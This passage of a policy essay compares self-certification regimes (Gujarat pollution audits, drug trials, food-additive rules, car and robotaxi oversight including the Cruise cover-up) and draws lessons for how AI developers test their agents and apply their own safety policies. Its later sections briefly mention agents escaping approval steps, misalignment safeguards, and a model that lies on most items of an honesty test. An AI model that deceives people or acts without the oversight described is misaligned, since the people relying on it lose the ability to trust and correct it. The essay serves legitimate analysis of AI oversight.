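- The auditor received a flat fee of about $900 from a central fund. Factories under the usual system paid about $480 on average, less than a proper audit typically cost.
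- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the colleges' earned more.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also took measurements at factories under the usual system to check how honest ordinary audits were. The auditors reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the colleges found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where a factory passes without looking suspiciously clean. Across all pollutants, 29% of the readings falsely showed a factory within the limit.

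The four changes cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest auditors.

Factories under the new rules also polluted less. Six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other factories. Limiting the influence of the most extreme readings, which the researchers believe were genuine, shrinks the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the proportion of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. That makes sense, since the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off water or electricity, for factories far over the limit. It had done this to about one factory in ten in the year before the trial.

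The trial is strong evidence that how an auditor is chosen, paid and checked affects what the auditor reports. It does not show how much each of the four changes contributed, because every factory in the new system got all of them. The researchers doubt that some of the changes would work alone. For example, an auditor paid a flat fee from a central fund would still want to please the factory if the factory could choose someone else next year. Readings rose sharply when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but that comparison was not randomised.

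### Auditors for AI developers

An outside reviewer can therefore still have a conflict of interest if the company under review chooses and pays them. Even under the Illinois ban on fees that depend on the result, an auditor who hopes to be rehired next year has a reason to be lenient. Verifiers under the FRONTIER Act would have the same incentive, as would those in a new Connecticut pilot program that the Institute for Law & AI describes.

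A public body could copy the outline of the Gujarat rules fairly easily. It could collect a fee from each developer, assign an auditor at random, and have a second team repeat a fifth of the tests without notice. But random assignment needs a reasonable number of competent auditors. Gujarat had between 34 and 42 audit firms in the trial, and far fewer organisations can test the most capable AI models.

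Repeating the tests would also be less conclusive for AI agents than for chimneys, where two laboratories using the same equipment should get similar answers. Two teams that try to make an AI agent misbehave may get very different results because one was more inventive, and an auditor accused of leniency could reasonably give that explanation. Developers and regulators would first have to agree on tests that different teams could repeat with similar results.

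The improvement might also be smaller in AI because spot checks, though well suited to catching invented results, are less suited to catching an honest auditor who makes a series of defensible choices that each lean slightly towards the client. Many of Gujarat's auditors seem to have made up readings, since they charged less than the measurements would have cost. The bank models instead leaned towards the banks through a series of defensible choices, under supervisors who had approved them.

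## Medicines and food ingredients: tests run by the seller

A company that wants to sell a new medicine designs, pays for and usually runs the clinical trials, and a regulator then decides whether the medicine can go on sale. For many food ingredients, US law lets the company make that decision itself. Comparing the two systems makes it possible to separate the harm caused by a seller running its own tests from the harm caused by letting it judge the results.

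### Who does what in a drug trial

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines and most food in the United States. A company must send the FDA its plans before it first tries a new drug on people, and the agency can stop a trial it considers unsafe. After running the trials, the company submits the results, usually with the records of individual patients so the FDA's statisticians can redo the analysis. The FDA, rather than the company, then decides whether to approve the drug.

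The company controls nearly everything between the trial plan and the submission. *Sponsors’ participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials* (Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche, 2012) examined 69 company-sponsored trials published in *The Lancet* in 2008 and 2009. Only one trial had academic researchers enter the data without the involvement of the sponsor or a contractor.

### How much the sponsor matters

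In 2017, Cochrane, an organisation that compiles medical research, published a review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues of the evidence on company sponsorship. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, the review pooled 75 studies that compared more than 8,000 trials. Company-sponsored studies were 27% more likely than others to report that the product worked, and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Flaws that the usual quality checks detect did not explain the difference.

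The gap also appears among the most cited trials. Siena and colleagues (2023), in *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by companies and 80% of those with mixed funding.

Company-funded trials may favor the company's drug for reasons other than bias. A company will spend tens of millions of dollars on a trial only if it expects its drug to do better, so the drugs that companies pay to test may be better ones. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) addressed this by comparing trials that had different sponsors but tested the same pair of psychiatric drugs, much as the German study compared different banks' estimates for the same borrower.

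For example, Wyeth compared its antidepressant Effexor with a rival, Prozac, over 15 years. ScienceBlog reports that Effexor did better in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of three trials with other funding. Three trials are too few to prove much, but Oostrom found the same pattern across hundreds of trials. On average, a drug looked about 50% more effective when its maker had paid for the trial. Observable differences in trial design did not explain this, but the failure to publish unfavourable trials explained part of it.

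### Tilting a trial without false data

A company that wants to show its new painkiller is better than an older one can choose a weak older drug to compare it with. It can also set the older drug's dose low, so that it relieves less pain, or high, so that it causes more side effects. The company could defend each choice, since doctors prescribe different drugs at different doses.

The company must also choose what to measure. It could record pain after two hours, six hours or a day, or ask how well patients slept. If the new drug is no better than the old one, luck will produce a statistically significant advantage on any one measure about 2.5% of the time. With ten independent measures, the chance of at least one such advantage is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%. The company can then present that measure as the most important one.

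Finally, if the trial still goes badly, the company may be able to leave it unpublished.

Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck, shows how a company's choice of comparison drug can help it play down a risk. In a large Merck-sponsored trial published in 2000, patients taking Vioxx had about four times as many heart attacks as those taking an older drug, naproxen. Merck said this was because naproxen protected the heart. The trial could not settle whether Merck was right because no patients had received a placebo. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004, after a trial with a placebo group found a higher risk of heart attacks and strokes among patients taking the drug. An article in ProMarket says that Merck hid the danger. But the FDA had also seen the 2000 results, and the drug's label carried no prominent information about them until 2002.

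### What the regulator saw and what doctors read

The FDA keeps records of the trials that companies submit, so researchers can find out which ones never reached a medical journal. Erick Turner, a psychiatrist who had once reviewed drugs for the agency, did this with colleagues in 2008 for 12 antidepressants that the FDA had approved. They compared the agency's verdict on each of 74 trials with what the company had published:

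| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

Of the 51 published trials, 48 (94%) appeared successful, but the FDA counted 38 successes in 74 trials (51%). The drugs looked about a third more effective in the published trials than in the FDA's data.

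*Comparative efficacy and acceptability of 21 antidepressant drugs* combined 522 trials, including unpublished ones, and found that all 21 drugs worked better than a placebo in adults, though mostly by a modest amount. Ioannidis (2008), in *Effectiveness of antidepressants*, had asked whether the drugs' effectiveness was a myth built from a thousand trials. That now looks too strong, because the benefit was real even though the companies had exaggerated it.

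The drug companies' selective publishing misled doctors far more than it misled the FDA, which had the failed trials in its files. But having those trials would do the FDA little good if its approval standard ignored them. The agency traditionally looked for two successful trials before approving a drug. If a drug does nothing and each trial has a 2.5% chance of a false success, two trials will both succeed about once in 1,600 attempts. If the company can run five trials, the chance of at least two successes rises to about one in 170. The FDA therefore has to know how many trials the company ran and count the failures too.

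*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the analysis for four newer antidepressants. The FDA judged 15 of their 30 trials positive. Of the other 15, the companies published seven accurately, presented two as positive and left six unpublished. For the older drugs, roughly one in ten such trials had been published accurately. The exaggeration of the drugs' efficacy fell from about a third for the older drugs to about a fifth for the newer ones.

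### What trial registration changed

Trial registration, in which researchers publicly record a trial and its main measure before they know the result, is one likely reason for the improvement. The US government opened its register, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000. Leading journals began to refuse unregistered trials in 2005, and a 2007 law made registration compulsory for most drug trials and required companies to post many of the results.

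The most striking evidence for registration comes from *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015), a study of 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all with funding from a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit. Of the 25 published later, when researchers could no longer choose their main measure after seeing the data, only two (8%) did.

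That is the natural reading, and the difference is too large to be luck, but other things changed over the same decades. Heart patients in later trials were more likely to be taking effective drugs already, which left less room for a new one to help. The dates don't fit perfectly either, because large heart trials take years and some of those published soon after 2000 must have begun before the register existed. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found that 33 of 120 very large trials, or 28%, significantly favoured the treatment, so neither of Kaplan and Irvin's periods looks typical.

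The government paid for all of these trials, so they also provide little evidence about commercial interests. If registration did cause the drop, academics with no drug to sell had been making their results look better than they were too, perhaps because journals and universities reward positive findings. A rule against choosing the measure afterwards would be useful even if nobody profited from the result. Oostrom, however, does link registration to commercial bias, and concludes that it may be effective in overcoming the sponsor's influence.

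Registration also needs somebody to compare the plan with the published article. Ben Goldacre, a doctor and campaigner for open trial data, and his colleagues did this for 67 trials in five leading journals, starting in 2015. In 58 of them, the researchers had left out promised measures or added new ones without saying so, and the problems were serious enough that Goldacre's team wrote to the journal to ask for a correction. The journals published fewer than half of those letters.

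### Who else would pay?

Companies reply, correctly, that there would be far less evidence without their money. Of the 600 heavily cited trials that Siena and colleagues studied, companies helped fund 409 and were the only funders of 303. Governments could fund more trials, but taxpayers would then pay to test products that mostly fail, while companies kept the profits from those that succeed. Drug Discovery News' *Sponsorship effect* reports that Oostrom herself would keep company funding and require companies to publish every result.

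The regulator takes company money too. Since 1992, drug companies have paid the FDA a fee with each application, and in return the agency aims to decide by a deadline. Such fees now cover roughly two-thirds of its spending on human medicines. The conflict is milder than a rating agency's, because a company pays whether or not its drug is approved and can't choose a more lenient regulator. The deadlines may do more harm than the fees. In 2008, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs, although FDA staff disputed the analysis.

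### When the company also makes the decision

Company money seems to affect research on food as well. Katan (2007), in *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?*, describes an analysis of research on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. None of the 16 experimental studies funded entirely by industry reported an unfavourable result, compared with seven of the 19 others. With food ingredients, however, often no regulator looks at the evidence behind the published claim.

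A 1958 law requires the FDA to approve food additives before they go on sale, but it exempts any substance that qualified experts generally recognise as safe. Congress had ingredients such as vinegar and spices in mind. Since 1997, the FDA has let companies decide for themselves whether a new ingredient qualifies, and has invited them to send in a notice. A company that sends no notice can sell the ingredient without the agency knowing it exists.

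Neltner, Alger and colleagues (2013), in *Conflicts of Interest in Approvals of Additives to Food*, looked at who had made the decision in all 451 notices that companies sent to the FDA between 1997 and 2012:

| Who decided that the ingredient was safe | Share of notices |
|---|---|
| An employee of the manufacturer | 22% |
| An employee of a consulting firm the manufacturer chose | 13% |
| An expert panel that the manufacturer or its consultant chose | 64% |
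| A standing panel that a third party chose | 0% |

One expert sat on 128 of the 290 panels, and more than three-quarters of the panels included at least one of the same ten people. An expert who regularly rejected ingredients would probably not have been invited so often, though those ten may have been the most experienced.

Neltner and colleagues did not check whether any decision was wrong, and they could study only companies that had voluntarily submitted a notice. Three of the researchers worked for the Pew Charitable Trusts, which was pressing for reform. Ten years later, Matouskova, Neltner and Maffini concluded in *Out of balance* (2023) that the conflicts persisted.

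FDA figures give some idea of how good the decisions were. *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe*, the agency's 2026 economic analysis, counts 1,215 notices that the FDA had finished dealing with by March 2025. The FDA had no questions about 79% of them and found the evidence insufficient in 2%, and in the other 19% the company asked it to stop evaluating. Some of those companies may only have wanted time to gather more data, but a company that expects a bad answer also has good reason to withdraw. About a fifth of the notices therefore failed to satisfy the regulator, even though the companies had chosen to submit their evidence.

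Nobody knows how the ingredients that companies never reported, which the FDA assumes number between 1,000 and 3,000, would do in a review. An article in Food Safety Magazine links one of them, tara flour, made from the seeds of a South American tree, to about 400 reports of illness. The FDA concluded only in 2024, about two years after the outbreak, that tara flour had never met the standard, according to Marler Blog's *FDA’s New GRAS Rule Cites Tara Flour*, written by a lawyer for the victims. In 2010, after reports of injuries and deaths among young drinkers, the FDA asked four makers of caffeinated alcoholic drinks for the reasoning behind their use of caffeine, and none had made a safety determination.

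### A duty to notify

In August 2026, the FDA proposed making the notices mandatory. A company would have to submit its reasoning before selling a new ingredient, but would not have to wait for an answer. According to *FDA Issues Proposed Rule on Substances Generally Recognized as Safe (GRAS)* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington, ingredients already on sale would need only a short form, without the evidence of safety. Failing to notify would not automatically violate food law, though the FDA might review the ingredient sooner. The public can comment until 9 December, and the requirement would take effect about 20 months after a final rule.

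Susan Mayne, who used to run the FDA's food programme, called the proposal a reasonable first step (Perrone, 2026, *FDA’s new additive list isn’t a ban — and won’t be checked*). But she warned that the agency would still not review most of these ingredients, and that including an ingredient on its public list would not mean the agency considered it safe. Industry officials say their internal reviews are as rigorous as the FDA's. The agency says only Congress can make its review compulsory.

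The victims' lawyer supports the rule but thinks it would not have kept tara flour off the shelves. According to the article in Food Safety Magazine, the FDA's own examples point to weak enforcement more than missing information, since the agency often did little once it knew about a dangerous ingredient. Both objections are reasonable, because a notice helps only if the regulator has the staff to read it and the power to act on it.

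The state laws on frontier AI are closer to this proposal than to the system for medicines, because developers must publish information but do not need approval before selling a model.

### Borrowing the rules for medicines

AI developers could keep control of their tests and still adopt the two most useful rules for medicines, which are to set the test and the pass mark in advance and to show someone else every result. Suppose a developer wants its agent to delete files without asking for approval. Before testing, the developer would file a plan with an outside body, stating which tasks it will use, how many times it will run them, how it will count ambiguous cases and what failure rate it will accept. Afterwards it would hand over the records of every run, including any it had abandoned. Its engineers could still run any other tests they liked, but the developer could remove the approval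 step only if the agent passed the registered test.

The plan would have to stay private until the test was over, and perhaps longer, because a developer could otherwise train the agent on the tasks. The outside body should still publish how many tests the developer registered and how many the agent passed. Customers who read only the developer's own account are like the doctors who saw 48 successes in 51 trials.

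Registration would deal well with moving thresholds and repeated attempts. It would do less to ensure that testers try hard to make the agent fail, although a plan could at least specify their hours and tools. Agents also change far more often than drugs. A developer may update its agent several times a year, and each significant update would need a new test.

Many tests of AI systems are easier to repeat than drug trials. A regulator would have to recruit thousands of patients and wait years to repeat a trial. An outside body with access to an agent could rerun many of the developer's tests in a few days, for little more than the cost of the computing power.

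## Cars: self-certification and the removal of the human driver

American carmakers decide for themselves whether a new model meets federal safety standards, much as food companies decide whether a new ingredient is safe. A carmaker's judgment deserves more trust than a food company's because outsiders can check it more easily and a false claim can cost the company far more. Driverless taxi companies also judge whether their software can drive without a human driver, which is much harder to check.

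### What stands behind a carmaker's word

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets minimum standards for equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags. A carmaker certifies that its vehicles comply and can then sell them. In the European Union, an authority has to approve a vehicle before it goes on sale, according to *Comparative Overview EU-US Vehicle Standards* by ETSC, a European road-safety group. NHTSA's *Recommended Best Practices for Importers of Motor Vehicles and Motor Vehicle Equipment* (2016) defends the American system as cheaper, quicker and able to bring new safety technology to market sooner.

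The standards come with written test procedures that an outsider with the right equipment can repeat. NHTSA has run its own compliance tests since 1968. The American Automotive Policy Council, the US carmakers' lobby, describes the system as "trust-but verify" and notes that the agency can pick new vehicles at random to test. A carmaker that discovers a safety defect must notify NHTSA and the owners and recall the vehicles. Injured people can also sue.

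Even a small chance of discovery can deter a carmaker from cheating. Suppose a company could save $20 a car by using a seat bracket that fails the standard. On 500,000 cars, it would save $10 million. A recall at $300 a car would cost it $150 million, so cheating would pay only if the chance of a recall were below about 7%. The carmakers' lobby says that its members therefore aim well above the minimum. That claim serves their interests, but these numbers make it plausible. The risk of a recall is a good answer to the claim that nothing offsets a company's bias.

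Approval before sale can also fail. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests in Europe and America because their software detected the test and cut emissions while it lasted. The cheating was discovered after researchers measured the cars' emissions on ordinary roads.

But spot checks cover only what is in the standards, and recalls often depend on the company admitting a problem. For about a decade, some General Motors (GM) employees knew about a faulty ignition switch that could cut the engine and disable the airbags. GM began recalling the cars in 2014, and its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

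It is hard to say which system produces safer cars. ETSC compares the rules, not their results. Americans die on the roads at a much higher rate than people in the EU, but they also drive more and wear seat belts less. A 2015 carmaker-funded study by Carol Flannagan and colleagues found that cars built to European standards protected people better in some kinds of crash, and cars built to American standards did better in others. But the study compared standards, and a fair test of self-certification would need the same standards under both systems.

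### Who decides that a car needs no driver

A taxi company saves the driver's wage by removing the driver, so, like a company selling AI agents, it has an interest in reducing human oversight. The federal standards do little to counter this interest because they mostly cover a car's equipment, not how well its software drives.

Unusual designs also weaken the spot checks. NHTSA (2020) maintains that its test procedures bind only its own testing, and that a carmaker can certify a vehicle even if the agency could not follow those procedures to test it. For example, a tester cannot follow a procedure that requires turning the steering wheel if the car doesn't have one.

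States decide who may run driverless cars. In California, a company needs permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test with a safety driver, to test without one, and then to offer a service. To charge passengers, it also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). Rules approved in April 2026 require a company to drive 50,000 test miles at each phase and submit a "structured safety case" (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*).

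Texas relies mostly on self-certification. A commercial operator gets the required authorisation by certifying that its own vehicles meet the state's requirements, such as insurance and registration. The authorisation is free and does not expire, according to TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. The state began enforcing these rules only in mid-2026, when it also opened a public complaint process.

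### Waymo's safety record

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, has the strongest evidence that a company can judge correctly when to remove the driver. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about three instead of 58. By the same comparison, they had 82% fewer crashes with any injury.

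Waymo did this analysis itself, but it had less room for judgement than an AI developer has in a safety test. It must report its crashes to NHTSA, and it publishes a list of the reports it used so that others can repeat the calculation. The main adjustment in its favour raises the human injury rate to account for crashes that people do not report to the police. Without that adjustment, the 82% would be about 74%.

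Waymo also worked with Swiss Re, which insures insurance companies, on a study of liability claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall. Compared with people driving the newest cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

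Waymo employed several of the study's authors. The injury result is also based on only two claims, compared with about 26 expected from human drivers, so the true reduction could plausibly be as low as 72%. But the company would find it hard to manipulate the count, because the people who thought a Waymo had harmed them decided whether to file a claim.

The record has limits. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Deaths are also too rare to compare with much confidence, since American drivers would cause only three or four over this distance. The record also spans many changes to Waymo's software, so it is better evidence of the company's past decisions than of its next update.

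### What Cruise told its regulators

Cruise, a driverless-taxi company that GM owned, needed the same permits in California as Waymo but crashed much more often. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compares their crash rates over their early driverless miles in San Francisco. Cruise had about 60 crashes per million miles and Waymo 14, while test cars with a safety driver had about 16. Cruise's figure comes from only about 730,000 miles and includes minor bumps, but the gap is large.

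In August 2023, the CPUC let Cruise expand its driverless service. The CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023) found that the company's safety plan reasonably addressed the expansion. Less than eight weeks later, on 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which ran her over and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, the taxi began pulling over and dragged her about 20 feet.

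Cruise had remote staff who could have looked at the scene, but the car moved before they could do so. Koopman (2024) argues in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the car should at least have needed their permission to move. Cruise had designed the manoeuvre to reduce danger after a crash, and in most crashes it may well have done so.

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging, including some of those who then briefed officials. In the briefings, Cruise employees played a video, or tried to, and did not mention the dragging aloud. Poor internet connections probably kept officials in three of the meetings from seeing the video properly. NHTSA received the full video that day, but Cruise left the dragging out of its written report and out of its next report on 11 October. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise first described the dragging in a report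 on 3 November. By then the DMV had suspended Cruise's driverless permit, saying it had learned of the dragging from another agency.

The fines were small:

| Authority | Penalty |
|---|---|
| CPUC | $112,500, the maximum, at $7,500 a day for 15 days |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million |
| Federal prosecutors | $500,000 |

Losing the permit hurt Cruise far more. The company stopped its driverless service across the country, recalled all 950 cars and cut 24% of its workforce. In December 2024, GM stopped funding the taxi business. Neither of California's two agencies had foreseen the problem, but because Cruise needed a permit, the DMV could take its cars off the road within about three weeks.

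Cruise and GM had meanwhile hired a law firm to investigate. In a report that Cruise (2024) made public, the firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish any intent to mislead them. That November, Cruise admitted to a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*).

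A company may admit to a charge partly to end a case, so the admission doesn't prove that the lawyers were wrong. The lawyers also uncovered many of the damaging facts, and prosecutors gave Cruise credit for publishing them. But the lawyers reached the conclusion that suited their clients on intent, the question that left the most room for judgement. Smith (2024), a law professor, noticed that the report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but doesn't cover GM's at all.

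### Tesla removes its safety monitors

Tesla opened a taxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with an employee in each car to monitor the software. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, announced the removal of these monitors in January 2026, before Texas began enforcing its authorisation rule. The Austin fleet did not appear to be running entirely without them until about seven months later (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*). The evidence came from a website that tracks the cars, according to IT之家's *数据显示，特斯拉Robotaxi在奥斯汀或已实现完全无监督运行* (2026), so the public had to rely on outside observers to learn how far Tesla had loosened its oversight.

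In September, Tesla said its taxis had driven more than a million miles unsupervised, up from 380,000 in late July, according to James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*. The human crash rates that Waymo uses give an idea of how much such a distance can show:

| Distance | Injury crashes expected from human drivers | Of these, serious or fatal |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 miles (one test phase in California) | 0.2 | 0.01 |
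| 1 million miles (Tesla, September 2026) | 4 | 0.2 |
| 25.3 million miles (claims study) | 95 | 5 |
| 271.3 million miles (Waymo, June 2026) | 1,024 | 58 |

A million miles is enough to reveal a car that injures people far more often than human drivers do. It provides almost no evidence about serious injuries, because average human drivers would probably cause none over that distance. California's test miles are even weaker evidence. A car that caused injuries at ten times the human rate would have about a 15% chance of completing 50,000 miles without injuring anyone. The test miles are therefore unlikely to make up for a poor safety case.

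Tesla's more recent record is in dispute. Motorhead (2026) finds in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a critic's reading of NHTSA's crash reports, that crashes involving Tesla's robotaxis have risen faster than the vehicles' mileage. The robotaxis have driven so few miles, however, that a handful of crashes could produce that result. Tesla also hopes to deliver its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, to private buyers by the end of 2026. Dow (2026) objects in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* that these buyers won't be able to use it.

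### Whether AI agents meet the same conditions

Self-certification of cars works best when harm is easy to measure, feedback comes often, a single failure does limited damage, and somebody can force a recall. General-purpose AI agents meet these conditions only partly.

The comparison with cars is weakest when it comes to measuring harm. A serious crash leaves a victim and usually a police report. A customer will probably notice if an AI agent makes a wrong payment, but may never find out that it leaked a document or left a security hole in a program. Nobody can calculate an equivalent of crashes per million miles until developers agree on what counts as a failure.

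Agents carry out so many tasks that developers get plenty of feedback on common mistakes, but rare failures are harder to rule out. To be 95% confident that a serious failure happens less than once in a million tasks, a developer needs about three million tasks without one, all checked well enough that a failure would have been noticed. The tasks must also resemble what the agent will do next, which is a safer assumption for a driverless taxi on mapped streets than for an agent that takes on any office job.

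A driverless taxi that fails endangers the people near it, while the damage from an AI agent's failure depends on what the agent can access. An agent that can pay invoices of up to $200 can't do much harm with any one payment, but an agent with administrator access could delete a company's records in minutes. Copies of an agent also share the same weaknesses, so an attacker who finds a trick that works on one customer's agent can try it on thousands of others.

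AI agents are easier to recall than cars, unless users have downloaded the model and run it on their own computers. But regulators' powers over AI are less settled. NHTSA can order a car recall under a long-standing law, while the US government had to resort to export controls for AI models.

The developer's own verdict may therefore be good enough for an agent with a narrow job, small spending limits and mistakes that customers can see, but it is much weaker for an agent with wide access to a company's systems. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says the department can restrict a driverless company's fleet size, locations and speeds when public safety requires it. A regulator could set similar limits for agents that fall in between, letting a developer drop an approval step for a few customers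 and low-risk actions first, and extending the permission as the agent builds a record that outsiders can check.

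## How AI developers have judged their own systems in practice

Outsiders can count a driverless taxi company's crashes, but the failures of AI agents are rarely so visible. The evidence on how well developers judge their agents comes mostly from the companies' own reports, a few outside reviewers, and people who have worked inside the companies. One of the most candid insiders is Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise the idea of a scaling policy in 2023 and later led the work on version 3 of Anthropic's policy.

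### Pressure inside Anthropic

Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, published in February 2026 on the day Anthropic released the new version of the policy, describes working under the old one. The old policy set capability thresholds, such as being able to help someone make biological weapons. If a model crossed one, Anthropic had to have certain safeguards in place. Many readers took this as a promise to pause if the safeguards weren't ready.

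Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that a model would cross one of the higher thresholds within two years. The company would then have needed security good enough to stop state-backed hackers from stealing the model. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that security in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or slowing it almost to a stop.

Finding that a model had crossed the capability threshold could have badly damaged the company. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant capabilities and that the safeguards were on track.

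Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. That view is hard to rely on, because people are bad at noticing this kind of bias in themselves and Karnofsky was advising on the policy at the time. The admission of pressure is more credible because it embarrasses the company, but it also helped justify a change Karnofsky had spent about a year pushing for.

The pressure came from the consequences of a finding, as it did for the German banks whose risk estimates set their capital requirements. Bank regulators responded by limiting how far a low estimate could reduce a bank's capital requirement. Anthropic instead reduced the consequences it would face for reporting a high risk.

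### Why Anthropic dropped the promise to pause

Under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic no longer implies that it will delay its models until its safeguards are strong enough. It sets public but non-binding goals for itself, recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, and describes the remaining danger in its risk reports.

Karnofsky's main reason against Anthropic pausing alone is that it would achieve little, since some companies not far behind would treat the pause as an opportunity. A pause might still be worthwhile if it alarmed governments into acting. But Karnofsky expects a long period in which a developer can no longer show that its models are safe but also can't convince anyone that they are dangerous. A company that paused during that period would seem to be raising a false alarm.

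Anthropic (2026) explained that its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't make a strong case that the biological risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't show that a novice could make a weapon with a model's help. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it finished.

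Karnofsky also expects the reports to become more honest. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to conclude that it met a standard before it could continue. In a risk report, it only has to describe the risk, whatever it is.

The obvious objection is that a company under pressure to rate itself favorably responded by reducing the consequences of an unfavorable rating. Karnofsky concedes that a policy flexible enough to let a company do the right thing also lets it do nothing, and he hopes that outsiders will compare companies' reports and shame the worst companies. The reports may well become more truthful but less consequential, which would help customers who want to know the risk but not people who were counting on Anthropic to stop.

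Karnofsky replies that little has been lost, since no frontier company would have paused for long because of such a policy. If so, the old promise was never a credible assurance. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving the impression that it was.

### Three disputes over companies' own rules

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and apparent breaches of them. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, sets out three disputes on the group's behalf, along with the companies' answers:

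| The company's own rule | What the company did | Its answer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI applies safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend) when a model's cybersecurity capability is High | In February 2026, it released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with that rating, and acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the standard | The wording was ambiguous, and the safeguards were meant only for models that can also work autonomously for long periods |
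| Google runs safety evaluations when an update materially improves performance | The same month, it updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, which scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1% | Its evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro applied. It later added that it had run further evaluations |
| xAI does not deploy a model that lies more than half the time on a test called MASK | In August 2025, a week after publishing the rule, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9% | The limit did not apply to a model designed for coding |

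OpenAI's answer is difficult to test. On its reading, the safeguards depend on whether a model can work autonomously for long periods, and the company says it has no robust way to measure that. The critics Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler thought the framework's wording was clear. Even if it wasn't, OpenAI could have chosen the more cautious reading. To its credit, the company raised the problem in its own safety report, though not until page 29.

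Google's high score doesn't prove that it was running a new model, since a model can do much better on reasoning problems when it has longer to think. But Google's rule refers to performance, so it should have applied whether or not the model was new. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation, and Gallagher infers that the Deep Think update had already been using that model. If Google did run further evaluations, the complaint is only that it didn't publish them, but outsiders had no way to check whether it had run them.

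The xAI case is the clearest because the rule set a numerical limit. A coding model can change files and run programs, so its lies may well do more harm than a chatbot's. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just under the 50% limit. One result this close to the limit isn't evidence of manipulation. But if the test had 1,000 questions, chance alone could move the score by about three percentage points, so a score of 49% doesn't establish that the model lies less than half the time.

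In each dispute, the company interpreted its own rule in a way that allowed the release, as one would expect if commercial interest biased its judgement. However, the Midas Project looks for breaches, so its list wouldn't include cases where a company interpreted an unclear rule against its own interest.

Just before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published the Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with the law and left its separate, more detailed scaling policy voluntary. The framework defines levels of risk, but Gallagher complains that it attaches no binding safeguards to them. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic was following the framework, because it requires so little.

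Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends both this framework and version 3 as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is reasonable to want while the technology changes this fast. But if the company keeps that flexibility, it can't also cite its compliance with the law as strong evidence that its models are safe.

### What outside reviewers made of Anthropic's reports

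METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's assessments in detail. It has repeatedly agreed that the danger was low but criticized how Anthropic reached or presented that conclusion.

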